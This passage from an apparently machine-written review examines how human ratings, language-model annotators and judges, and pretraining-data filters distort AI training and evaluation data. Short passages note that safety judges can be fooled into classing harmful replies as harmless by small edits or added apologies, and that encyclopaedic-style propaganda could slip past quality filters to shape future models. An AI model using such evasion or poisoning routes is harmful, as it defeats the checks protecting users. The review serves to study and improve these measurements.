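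These percentages overstate how often people contradicted themselves. The replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 conflicting PRISM pairs. In the others, a person may have given different scores because one reply was better. The paper's appendix reports a much higher rate for PRISM, about 55% of 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity threshold. PRISM's participants scored several models' replies to the same message, so many of these additional pairs probably contain different replies.

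All 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged that three pairs made equivalent requests and that the other four differed in ways that should affect the score, such as how graphic a requested story was. By the appendix's definitions, the ratings in about 106 of the 240 conflicts differed in the direction this researcher expected, so these conflicts are evidence of careful rating.

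The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence. Their paired scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Whether two requests are equivalent is a judgement, but few people would defend a gap that large.

### What 44 cases can establish

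For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM conflicts in which the prompt, the reply and the model were the same. This left 44 pairs of scores, and the two scores in a pair differed by 35 points on average. Of the 44 pairs, they classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

The sample is small, and one person can account for several cases because three scores for one greeting make three pairs. It contains only conflicts, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of all ratings are non-attitudes.

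A more serious problem is that the result is partly built into the classification. The researchers report that all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar exchanges were non-attitudes, and that no conflicts over subjective or value-laden content were. But one of their criteria for a non-attitude was that nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about such content, so conflicts over greetings would nearly always qualify. They acknowledge that they could not observe what raters were thinking and that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

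Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political content, although the paper argues that the problem matters most for value judgements. Random scores for greetings waste money and add noise, but they are unlikely to teach a model much about right and wrong.

The results may also apply less to the data that most reward models use, because PRISM's participants scored replies, whereas developers commonly train on comparisons between replies. Someone who scores every reply 20 points lower on a bad day is inconsistent by the paper's test, but would still choose the same reply from each pair. Comparisons also have problems, since psychologists have found that people sometimes choose one option but score the other higher. To learn how stable people's choices are, researchers would need to have them repeat the same comparisons.

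### When a filter changes the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what happens to harm ratings when developers remove inconsistent raters. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They then compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied in random sets of that rater's scores. Most raters' scores varied less within themes, which suggests that the ratings reflect real views.

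The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. In the paper, removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who regards this filter as routine cleaning could therefore make an assistant stricter without intending to.

The 13.2-point figure is the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict. Using only the more consistent raters reversed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent ones reversed 11. The headline figure of 18.6% may combine both counts, since 17 is 18.6% of about 91 prompts and the combined 28 is 18.6% of about 150. Because using either half reversed some verdicts, part of the effect may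 come from changing the panel on borderline prompts.

The measure of inconsistency may also favour strict raters. A person who scores almost every request about weapons close to 100 will have a small spread within that theme. Someone who scores a history question differently from a request for instructions will have a larger spread, and the filter may remove them for making that distinction. It is therefore unclear whether the remaining raters are better judges of harm and, as the researchers acknowledge, whether the filter improves the reward model.

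### Objections and replies

The PluriHarms data partly support a possible argument for current practice, that errors average out over many raters. For two equivalent requests about finding flaws in software, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, yet the average scores were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3). For the reactor requests, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording had shifted the group's scores as a whole. Adding more raters would not remove such a shift, and developers often have only a few raters per item anyway.

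Another objection is that better statistics could handle the problem, for example by estimating each rater's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four kinds of response need different remedies, and that no statistical adjustment can extract a view from someone who has none. Their reply is right about badly worded questions, which someone has to rewrite, but less convincing about non-attitudes, because a statistical model that learned to give random answers almost no weight would be doing what the paper recommends.

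Inattention may explain some of the conflicts. The researchers answer that conflicts also occurred among people who passed attention checks, and varied with the wording and the type of content. Boredom could still explain the greeting scores at least as well as a lack of opinion. Developers would probably discard the scores either way.

By the paper's estimate, repeating 5% of the questions would add about $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project, which seems modest for a check on whether people answer consistently. But like other tests of reliability, repetition would not reveal that one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.

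Human ratings may become less important, because developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and use AI models to compare replies. But Lambert reports that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Human judgement also remains necessary where no program can check the answer, as with tone or the limits of acceptable advice.

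### Teaching raters to fit the formula

If people's answers do not match a reward model's assumptions, developers can change the model or try to change the answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change the answers.

One study used a simple driving game in which players lose a point for each move, gain one for each coin and gain 50 for reaching the destination. After learning the rules, participants watched pairs of clips showing short routes and chose the route they preferred. This question is ambiguous. One route might collect coins while heading the wrong way, and another could head straight for the destination but stop before arriving. The first earns more points within the clip, but the second reflects better decisions.

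A learning program has to assume that people judge routes either by total points or by the quality of the decisions, measured by how much a route loses compared with the best possible play. Either standard can serve as r in the logistic formula. Most programs assume total points. The researchers tried to move people towards each standard in turn, and compared their choices with those of a control group.

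| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards total points | Towards quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure for each route | 39 to 43 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Taught people to calculate the figure | 10 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Significant shift | No shift |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Small but significant shift | No significant shift |

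In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A follow-up added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, so that a good decision could end badly. In the follow-up, neither new question significantly shifted answers towards its intended standard. The question about immediate outcomes instead moved people significantly towards judging the decisions, so designers cannot assume that a new wording will have the effect they want.

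The changes usually helped the learning program, which more often inferred rewards that led to near-perfect driving when people's choices fitted its assumptions. But the group that learned to calculate total points and then judged routes in the same game made choices that led to worse driving than the control group's.

### Better measurement or steering?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people expressed their preferences, without trying to change the preferences themselves. That description is reasonable for the game, where everyone had learned the same point values and the researchers therefore knew what a successful program should recover. The original question left people to guess which standard to use. Clarifying it improves the measurement, just as a survey improves when it specifies whether "income" means before or after tax.

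No such list of points exists for political advice or a joke about religion. If people form many of these views while answering, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, training raters to apply a standard may create the preference that the instrument then records. A developer who teaches raters to value short replies will get data that favour short replies. This is legitimate if the developer takes responsibility for the decision, but presenting the result as a discovery about what people want would be misleading.

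Researchers may choose a standard for reasons unrelated to what raters care about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention, as one advantage, that some assumptions about preferences make the learning program simpler or let it learn from fewer examples. In the control groups, people's choices were already closer to judging decisions than to adding up points, so training raters to add up points moved them away from how they would naturally answer.

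Raters can also deliberately influence what an AI system learns. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes set aside their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

The researchers also suggest collecting separate datasets under different standards instead of picking one. In their example, comparing outcomes shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, while comparing decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. Developers learn more by asking both questions and keeping the answers separate than by training all raters to answer the same way.

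The experiments are small and have limited direct relevance to chatbots. When raters judge a single reply, the different standards largely coincide. The distinction matters more for AI agents that carry out long tasks, where a reckless decision may still lead to a good result.

### Sorting preference data by value

A typical preference record contains a prompt, two replies and a choice, but no reason for the choice. Developers who reuse the data therefore cannot easily tell which values they are training into a model. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to identify these values by sorting the records into seven groups of values, which they derived from articles in philosophy and related fields.

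Five researchers labelled 6,501 items from hh-rlhf, a widely used dataset that the AI company Anthropic released. They agreed closely in a trial on 200 items (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85). "Information seeking" accounted for 37% of the items and "wisdom and knowledge" for 31%, while "justice and human and animal rights" accounted for only 3%. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to the whole dataset. They checked 500 of its results and found that 84% were correct.

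The classifier's results for hh-rlhf reveal a weakness in the method:

| Value | Share of chosen replies | Share of rejected replies |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice and human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

The two columns are almost identical, though they should differ if the labels captured what raters favoured. They are so similar because each label covers the whole conversation, and the chosen and rejected versions of a conversation are usually about the same thing. In one conversation labelled "wisdom and knowledge", the user asks which branch of the military has the most personnel, and the assistant replies "the United States military". The label fits the topic, but the reply shows little wisdom or knowledge.

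The method is therefore more useful as an inventory of subjects. It shows that hh-rlhf gives a model few conversations about rights to train on, whichever replies the raters chose. Reading the items also showed that some chosen replies were objectionable, including a mocking answer to a question about how to make society worse for women. A rater may have picked it only because the alternative was worse, but the reward model still learns to score it higher than the alternative.

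### Inferring the rules behind the choices

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, focus on the choices themselves. In constitutional AI, a language model compares replies using a written list of principles. Their method works backwards, by looking for a short list of principles from which a language model can reproduce the choices people made:

1. A language model reads each pair of replies and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
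2. A program groups similar suggestions together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the program counts how often the result matches the human choice.
5. The program discards principles that rarely apply or do not help, and keeps the best of the rest.

The researchers used the first four steps to look for biases in PRISM and in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two models. A principle unrelated to people's choices would match about 50% of them.

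| Principle: select the reply that | Chatbot Arena: choices matched | PRISM: choices matched |
|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| uses a numbered list | 62.3% | 71.6% |
| puts neutrality before information | 40.8% | 58.0% |

The preference for long replies is weak but applies to about 97% of the pairs, while the preference for numbered lists in PRISM is stronger but applies to only 18%. Neutral replies tended to win in PRISM and lose in Chatbot Arena. PRISM's conversations were often about controversial subjects, so this difference may reflect the topics as much as the raters. Training on one dataset instead of the other could make an assistant noticeably more or less evasive.

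None of this proves that raters followed these rules. They may prefer a long reply because it contains more useful information. Findeis and colleagues also caution that several lists of principles could explain the same data equally well, and the results depend on how a language model interprets phrases such as "overly long". The method is better at finding suspicious patterns than at explaining them, though a pattern can influence a reward model whether or not anyone intended it.

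Explanations of group differences need particular care. Findeis and colleagues tried to explain why PRISM participants born in one region liked the model Mistral-7b more than others did, and the inferred principles suggested a taste for concise replies. But they used only 30 pairs, all selected because the participant preferred that model, and had no separate data to test the explanation.

### How much is left to the rater

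Even with a published list of principles, raters must decide which to put first when they conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. A good reply should be accurate, refer the user to a doctor when necessary and avoid causing needless anxiety. Two raters following this same list can disagree. One who puts accuracy first may prefer a reply that mentions depression, diabetes and brain tumours, while one who puts reassurance first will reject it.

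Buyl and colleagues call this freedom alignment discretion and compare it with the discretion of judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles. But judges work within a system of precedent and review that allows others to correct them, while a rater's choice can affect millions of conversations through training before anyone examines it.

To measure discretion, the researchers determine which reply each principle favours and compare the results with the rater's choice. When principles conflict, the choices show which ones raters tend to put first. When the principles do not conflict and the rater still chooses against them, the researchers treat the choice as arbitrary. They found that such choices were frequent in hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, and that raters often had to decide for themselves because the principles did not determine which reply to choose.

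A choice that seems arbitrary could have a good reason that the list of principles omits. It could also be a mistake, or a non-attitude of the kind that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. Researchers cannot tell which it is from only one choice per pair.

The priorities can also change during training, so auditing the ratings is no substitute for auditing the finished assistant. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models trained on human choices could closely reproduce the raters' priorities, but language models trained with those reward models did not necessarily do so. The priorities of three commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also differed considerably from those in the human data.

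### Newer audits and the data they cannot reach

Researchers have continued to audit preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues cite 2024 work that proposes simple measures for comparing preference datasets, and 2025 work that automatically produces readable descriptions of what raters favour. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a framework for auditing bias caused by the rater's state. Such an audit could matter in long sessions, since Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on people's preferences as an open question.

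Ghafouri and colleagues object that audits of what raters favour usually assume the raters have a preference. Random answers also limit how well any description of the raters' values can match the data. If 20% of choices were random, even a perfect description would match only about 90% of the data, because half of the random choices would match by luck. An auditor who does not know the share of random answers cannot tell whether a poor match comes from a bad description or from raters who had no preference.

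Most of these audits also depend on datasets that someone chose to publish. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no openly available model had been released with all of its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. Outsiders can examine hh-rlhf, but they cannot check the instructions, screens and raters behind the assistants that most people use.

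## Language models and filters as measuring tools

Language models now do much of the labelling and rating that developers once paid people to do. They sort messages into categories, grade other models' replies and score web pages for inclusion in training data. A label from a model can cost a fraction of a cent, but someone still has to choose the model, write its instructions and decide how many items to send at once. These choices are part of the measuring instrument, just as the screen layout is when people do the labelling.

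### The same tweets, labelled 84 ways

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, measured how much the settings matter. They took the 3,000 tweets that people had labelled in the experiment with five screen layouts, and had seven language models label them for offensive language and hate speech. The definitions stayed the same throughout, but three other things varied:

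- The model labelled both categories in one request, with either category first, or in two separate requests.
- It received the tweets one at a time or in batches of six.
- It gave only labels, or also stated its confidence in each label from 0% to 100%.

This makes twelve task designs, any of which a careful researcher might have used. The researchers tried each design with seven models and ran each of the 84 combinations three times.

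Rerunning the same combination of model and design produced almost the same labels, with a median kappa of 0.91. Changing the design while keeping the model reduced the median to 0.76, and agreement with the majority of human annotators was only 0.54. A team that checked its set-up only by rerunning it would conclude that the labels were dependable and miss the larger variation between designs.

The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the combination. The choice of model mattered most. Averaged over all designs, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

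The effect of a design also depended on the model. The table shows how the share of tweets with each label changed, in percentage points, when tweets arrived in batches.

| Model | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −4.5 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.1 | +3.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −5.5 | +8.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +0.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −20.0 | +11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −5.3 | −4.2 |
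| Llama 4 | −5.9 | −0.8 |

Batching cuts the cost by about 76%, so a team might choose it to save money and unknowingly change its results. No standard correction would undo the change, because batching raised the hate speech rate for three models and lowered it for four.

### How the margin of error grows

Researchers who estimate a rate from 3,000 tweets usually report a margin of error that accounts only for which tweets happened to be sampled. Reiter and colleagues added the other sources of variation one at a time.

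| Variation included | Margin for offensive language | Margin for hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tweets | ±1.5 points | ±1.7 points |
| Also repeated runs | ±1.6 points | ±1.8 points |
| Also task design | ±11.1 points | ±11.4 points |
| Also choice of model | ±12.8 points | ±17.7 points |

They summarise the increase as a "design effect", the total variance divided by the variance from sampling alone. It was 76.7 for offensive language and 110.6 for hate speech. The margin of error grows with the square root of the variance, so a design effect of 76.7 makes the margin almost nine times as wide. If the labelling added no variation of its own, a random sample of 39 tweets would give the same margin for offensive language, and 27 tweets would for hate speech.

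The design effect depends partly on sample size. With 300 tweets, the sampling variance would be ten times as large, and the same differences between models and designs would give a design effect of about 8.5 for offensive language. The margins in percentage points are therefore a better guide to how far to trust a result. Labelling more tweets would narrow the part of the margin that comes from sampling, but not the part that comes from differences between models and designs.

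The widest margins are calculated as if the model and design had been picked at random from those tested, so a team with good reasons for preferring one model faces less uncertainty. One of the seven models, Llama 3.1 8B, was inconsistent, with a kappa as low as 0.19 between repeated runs. It probably inflates the margins, but leaving it out raises the median agreement between designs only from 0.76 to 0.78.

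### Comparison with human annotators

People's labels for these tweets also changed with the layout, but less. To compare the two, Reiter and colleagues used only the six prompt designs that did not ask for confidence, since none of the human layouts did. The standard deviation of the offensive language rate was 4.6 points across the models' prompt designs and 3.3 points across the human layouts. For hate speech, it was 5.1 and 2.7 points. The models were 1.4 times as sensitive as people for offensive language and 1.9 times for hate speech, although the prompts and the layouts did not vary in the same ways.

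Tests on people would not have predicted how the models behaved. Asking about both categories together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points, but raised the share that the models called offensive by 2.7 points.

### Stated confidence as a warning sign

A language model's stated confidence in a label can be a poor guide to whether a person would agree, which limits its use for choosing which labels a person should check. Reiter and colleagues grouped labels by stated confidence and compared that confidence with how often the labels matched another label for the same tweet. The two differed by an average of 5 to 6 percentage points when the other label came from a different design, 7 to 10 when it came from another run, and 16 to 22 when it came from a human annotator.

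The scores also depended on the settings. Batching lowered average confidence in the offensive language labels by 6.6 points. Asking for confidence scores changed the labels too, raising the offensive language rate by 2.3 points and lowering the hate speech rate by 1.0.

Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence scores cannot replace a comparison of designs. This is right for anyone estimating a rate, because the scores do not show how far the rate would move under another design. But the scores help to find unstable labels. Tweets with low confidence were more likely to change labels between designs (AUC 0.68 to 0.93, depending on the model and category). A team with money to check a few hundred tweets by hand could reasonably start with the low-confidence ones.

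The experiment covers two subjective categories, and models may be much more consistent on questions with clear answers. It did not vary the wording of the instructions or the worked examples, which could add further variation, and it did not include the Claude or Gemini models. GPT-5.4 was the most consistent across designs, with an average kappa of 0.84, so newer models may be even more consistent. The researchers did not train classifiers on the labels, so it is unknown whether training would average out some of the differences, as it did with the human labels. The results also do not show whether the right hate speech rate is 14.5%, 53.0% or somewhere in between.

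### Models as judges

Developers also use language models to grade other models' replies, because having people read thousands of replies for each new version is slow and expensive. The usual evidence that this works is that the model's grades correlate with people's. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the human grades are often inconsistent and the model may be grading something other than what it is meant to grade.

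Their main example is SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings that many researchers use to test model judges. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated fluency, meaning whether the individual sentences were well written and grammatical, from 1 to 5. One later project asked its model judge for a rating from 1 to 3 that also covered spelling and punctuation. Another used the original definition but called the lowest score "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. A third asked which of two summaries was more fluent without defining the word. A high correlation with the SummEval ratings would mean something slightly different in each project.

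Chehbouni and colleagues also review evidence of systematic errors in model judges, which can favour a reply because of its position or length, or because it came from a related model. Favouring related models is a particular problem when a company uses its own model to compare its products with a competitor's. Judges that screen for safety can be easy to fool. In one experiment, small changes to harmful replies led a judge to classify up to 100% of them as harmless, and in another, adding an apology could have the same effect. A judge's written explanation is little help in catching these errors, because it can sound plausible without describing what determined the grade.

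The critique is a position paper based on a selective review of the literature, and newer judges may have fewer of these faults. Its point that human ratings are inconsistent also supports the judges, because a low correlation with such ratings is weak evidence that a judge is bad. Human raters have some of the same habits, including a mild preference for long replies. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that model judges could spare people from reading traumatic material. But they warn against using them on contested questions such as hate speech, where models tend to agree with one another more than people do. Replacing annotators with a model would then remove disagreement from the data even though people still disagree.

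### Choosing among many plausible measures

Researchers once had to use whatever measure they could get. Dell and Rambachan (2026) argue in *The Measurement Revolution?* that cheap AI labels now let researchers produce many plausible measures, so the problem has become choosing between them. Someone studying uncertainty about economic policy could count newspaper articles that contain certain words, ask a language model whether each article conveys such uncertainty, or consider only federal policy. These choices are all defensible, but they may show uncertainty rising and falling at different times.

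Researchers may, deliberately or not, keep trying models and prompts until they get the result they hoped for. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, warn that seemingly innocuous choices of model and prompt can produce very different estimates. In their tests on congressional bills and financial headlines, some estimates changed sign. Dell and Rambachan cite research that repeated annotation tasks from 21 published studies and found that a few rephrased prompts could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant.

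One response is to define the concept as whatever a particular model and prompt produce. Dell and Rambachan reject this because two researchers using different models would no longer be studying the same thing, and with each new model, researchers would have to ask whether to revisit every earlier finding.

Labels on which several models agree can still be wrong. Models tend to make the same mistakes because they have similar designs, learn from overlapping text and go through similar training on human preferences. A majority vote removes most independent errors, but if three models mislabel the same 10% of messages in the same way, all three agree on the wrong labels and the vote is still wrong on 10%. According to research that Dell and Rambachan cite, more capable models make more similar errors, so this problem may grow as models improve.

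They recommend having experts label a random sample of the same items using a written definition, and then correcting the model's result:

corrected rate = model's rate on all items + (experts' rate − model's rate, both on the checked items)

Suppose a model flags 30% of 10,000 articles. Experts check a random 200 of the 10,000 and flag 50, while the model flagged 64 of the same 200. The model's rate is 7 percentage points too high in this sample, so the corrected estimate is 23%. If the experts and the model disagreed on 22 of the 200, the margin of error is between 4 and 5 points. Using the experts' 200 labels alone would give a margin of 6 points.

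Researchers can use this method without knowing why the model makes errors. A worse model only widens the margin of error, and two teams using different models will still estimate the same quantity. Dell and Rambachan suggest that a couple of hundred careful labels are often enough for a yes-or-no question if the model is reasonably accurate. But every item must have some chance of being selected for the sample. Checking only articles that contain certain keywords would not work, because the model may make different errors on articles without them.

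The corrected figure is only as good as the experts' labels. People's hate speech labels also depend on their screen layout, so correcting a model with those labels would move its estimate towards whichever rate that layout produced. Dell and Rambachan accept that the experts' definition may be flawed, but argue that other people can read, dispute and improve it, which they cannot do with the inner workings of a model.

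Sometimes nobody can collect a random sample. For example, researchers use models to estimate poverty from satellite images in places too dangerous to survey, but the survey data they need to check the estimates come from safer places. They have to assume that the model's errors are similar in both, even though models often do worse in places unlike those in their training data.

### Word blocklists

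Developers also use models to help select the text that other models learn from. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is too large to sort by hand, so developers use filters. These filters are sampling instruments because a model learns nothing from the pages they remove.

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes every page that contains a listed word. C4, a widely used collection of web text, relied on a list originally made to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. Removing a whole page because of one word is a much bigger loss than failing to suggest a harmless phrase.

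In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) grouped 100,000 of the pages that the list had removed from C4 by topic, and found that only 31% belonged to largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Words for sexual orientations were more likely to appear on removed pages than words for racial or ethnic groups. They read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual.

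They also used software to estimate each page's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. These figures may exaggerate the difference, because the software had learned dialects from tweets. Some words on the blocklist, such as a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed, could also lead it to classify a page as African American English. Still, the gap is large, and it fits the earlier finding that annotators are more likely to label a tweet in African American English as offensive when they do not know its dialect.

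### Quality classifiers

A more flexible filter learns what good text looks like from examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Developers choose a small collection of text that they consider good.
2. A program converts these documents, and a random selection of ordinary web pages, into lists of numbers.
3. A classifier learns to tell the two groups apart.
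4. It scores every page by how likely the page is to belong to the good group.
5. Developers keep the pages with the highest scores, such as the top 10%.

An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of each would give a page the score

score = G / (G + W)

where G is how common such a page is in the good collection and W is how common it is on the web. A page of a kind three times as common in the good collection scores 0.75, while one that is equally common in both scores 0.5. A page can therefore lose points simply because there are many others like it on the web, however well written it is.

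The score depends entirely on the examples, and developers have chosen very different ones.

| Filter | Examples of good text | What counts in a page's favour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Resembling an encyclopaedia, a book or something Reddit users liked |
| LLaMA | Wikipedia | Resembling an encyclopaedia |
| DCLM | Simple explanations from a Reddit forum, and instructions with answers | Explaining something or answering a question |
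| FineWeb-Edu | Pages that a language model rated as educational | Resembling teaching material |

The texts that GPT-3's filter used as examples of quality are not a neutral standard. A diary or a family recipe can be well written and still look nothing like an encyclopaedia. The examples included pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, so Reddit's users influenced what the filter kept.

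In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues tested a copy of GPT-3's filter on articles from American high school newspapers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the research as showing that filters trained on Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. A model trained on the filtered text would be trained on less writing from other areas, though no developer had decided that such writing was worse.

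Which examples a quality classifier learns from can matter, even when they all come from the same source. In tests on French text, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that changing these examples affected the final language model's performance more than randomness in the language model's training did.

### Educational content or encyclopaedic style

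The FineWeb-Edu filter is a classifier trained to imitate the ratings of a much larger language model, which scored a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running the large model on the whole web would cost too much. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) warns that such a filter can inherit any systematic bias in the large model's ratings.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether the filter responds to style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, telling it to keep the information the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% or 7% of the pages went from failing to passing the usual threshold of 3. Two similar filters showed larger average increases, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined with FineWeb-Edu.

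Some of the increase may have been justified, since a clearer page can be more educational, and the rewriting model may have added or changed information. The researchers also had three people rate 100 pages using the large model's instructions. The people's ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's, which suggests that the original labels were too high. But the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap for ordinary pages may be smaller.

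Anyone who wants to influence future models could exploit this weakness by publishing propaganda in an encyclopaedic style. The filter may also reject an honest writer's page because its style is informal, even if the page teaches the same thing as a Wikipedia article.

### Which people the filters remove

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared seven filters on samples from Common Crawl. They counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed, and looked up those people's gender and origin in public databases. The table shows four of the filters. "Post-colonial" here covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

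| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of mostly sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of mostly racist and misogynistic words | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia examples | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit-link examples | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The list of sexual words removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, partly because many of those removed were of pornographic actors. The quality classifiers removed far more text and affected men more. The results cover only people well known enough to appear in the databases, so they may not apply to private individuals.

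The quality classifiers kept harmful sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall. The one trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. The one trained on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. A developer who treats "high quality" as a proxy for "harmless" will therefore end up with a higher concentration of harmful text.

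A newer audit also covers guardrails, which are models that check what users ask an AI system and what it replies. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters and three guardrails on sentences that mention gender or origin. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. Llama-Guard, a guardrail from Meta, flagged 38.1% and 21.5%, respectively. Mentions of women were also flagged more often than mentions of men.

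These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. They show that the systems treated the groups differently within that set, but not what share of all sentences about each group the systems would flag. A fair estimate of how much text about transgender people the filters remove from training data would need a random sample of the web.

Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. These figures probably overstate how often the systems are wrong, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students agreed moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.46.

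They marked some sex work advertisements for removal because the text objectified women, and marked others to keep because removing them would make sex workers less visible. Both concerns are reasonable, and whoever builds a filter has to put one first, so better accuracy would not settle every case.

### Filters for images and captions

Developers who train models on captioned images often filter the images with CLIP, a model that converts an image and its caption into two lists of numbers and scores how similar the lists are. They keep the pairs with the highest scores. This removes many useless captions, such as file names, but a good caption can also score badly if it describes something rare in CLIP's training data.

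*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) examines this kind of filtering on CommonPool, a large public collection. The filtering excluded data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates than other data. Some groups that were already scarce became scarcer. The groups are approximate because the researchers had to infer who was in the data from the images, captions and websites.

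### The case for filtering

Leaving web text unfiltered is also a choice, and usually a poor one, because Common Crawl contains large amounts of garbled, repetitive and uninformative text, and training on it wastes computing power. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small language models on web text filtered with increasing strictness, and tested them on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. With four of the five collections of good examples used for filtering, accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter. With the fifth, a collection of mathematical web pages, accuracy fell when the filter was too strict, probably because the remaining text was too specialised.

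The improvement did not come from making the training data more like the good examples. With most of the collections, strict filtering eventually made the models worse at predicting the text in the good collection, sometimes worse than models trained on unfiltered text. Nait Saada and colleagues attribute this to the scoring method, which ranks pages higher when they are unlike the ordinary web and so is better at removing noise than at finding text that resembles the examples. This is a good reason to filter, but only a weak reason to believe that the highest-scoring pages are the best.

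The benefit also depends on the test. The best filter used the ARC-Easy questions themselves as its examples of good text, so it looked for text resembling the test. Developers who judge a filter by school-style questions will tend to choose one that favours school-style text, and they will not notice the harm to a model that has to understand slang or dialect.

Removing toxic text from training data makes a model less likely to produce it, but also lowers the model's scores on other tests and makes it worse at recognising toxicity, according to research cited in both audits by Stranisci and co-workers. A company building a children's tutor might accept that loss more readily than one building a moderation tool. Either company would need to examine what its filter removed. Dodge and colleagues could do this for C4 because a version without the blocklist was available, but Stranisci and Hardmeier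 found that most developers release neither their filters nor the discarded text.

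## Tests that expose a biased instrument

Someone reading the text that a filter threw away can spot a mistake only if they know what the filter should have kept. Testing any other instrument also starts with a clear idea of what it should measure. Jacobs and Wallach recommend writing down the construct, the recorded quantity and the assumed link between them before using the data.

Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, gives the example of a hiring tool that records "employee quality" as a person's average salary over the last three years. Suppose a company builds such a dataset from the payroll of its 2,000 staff, to train a program that ranks job applicants. The assumed link is

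salary = a + b × quality + random error

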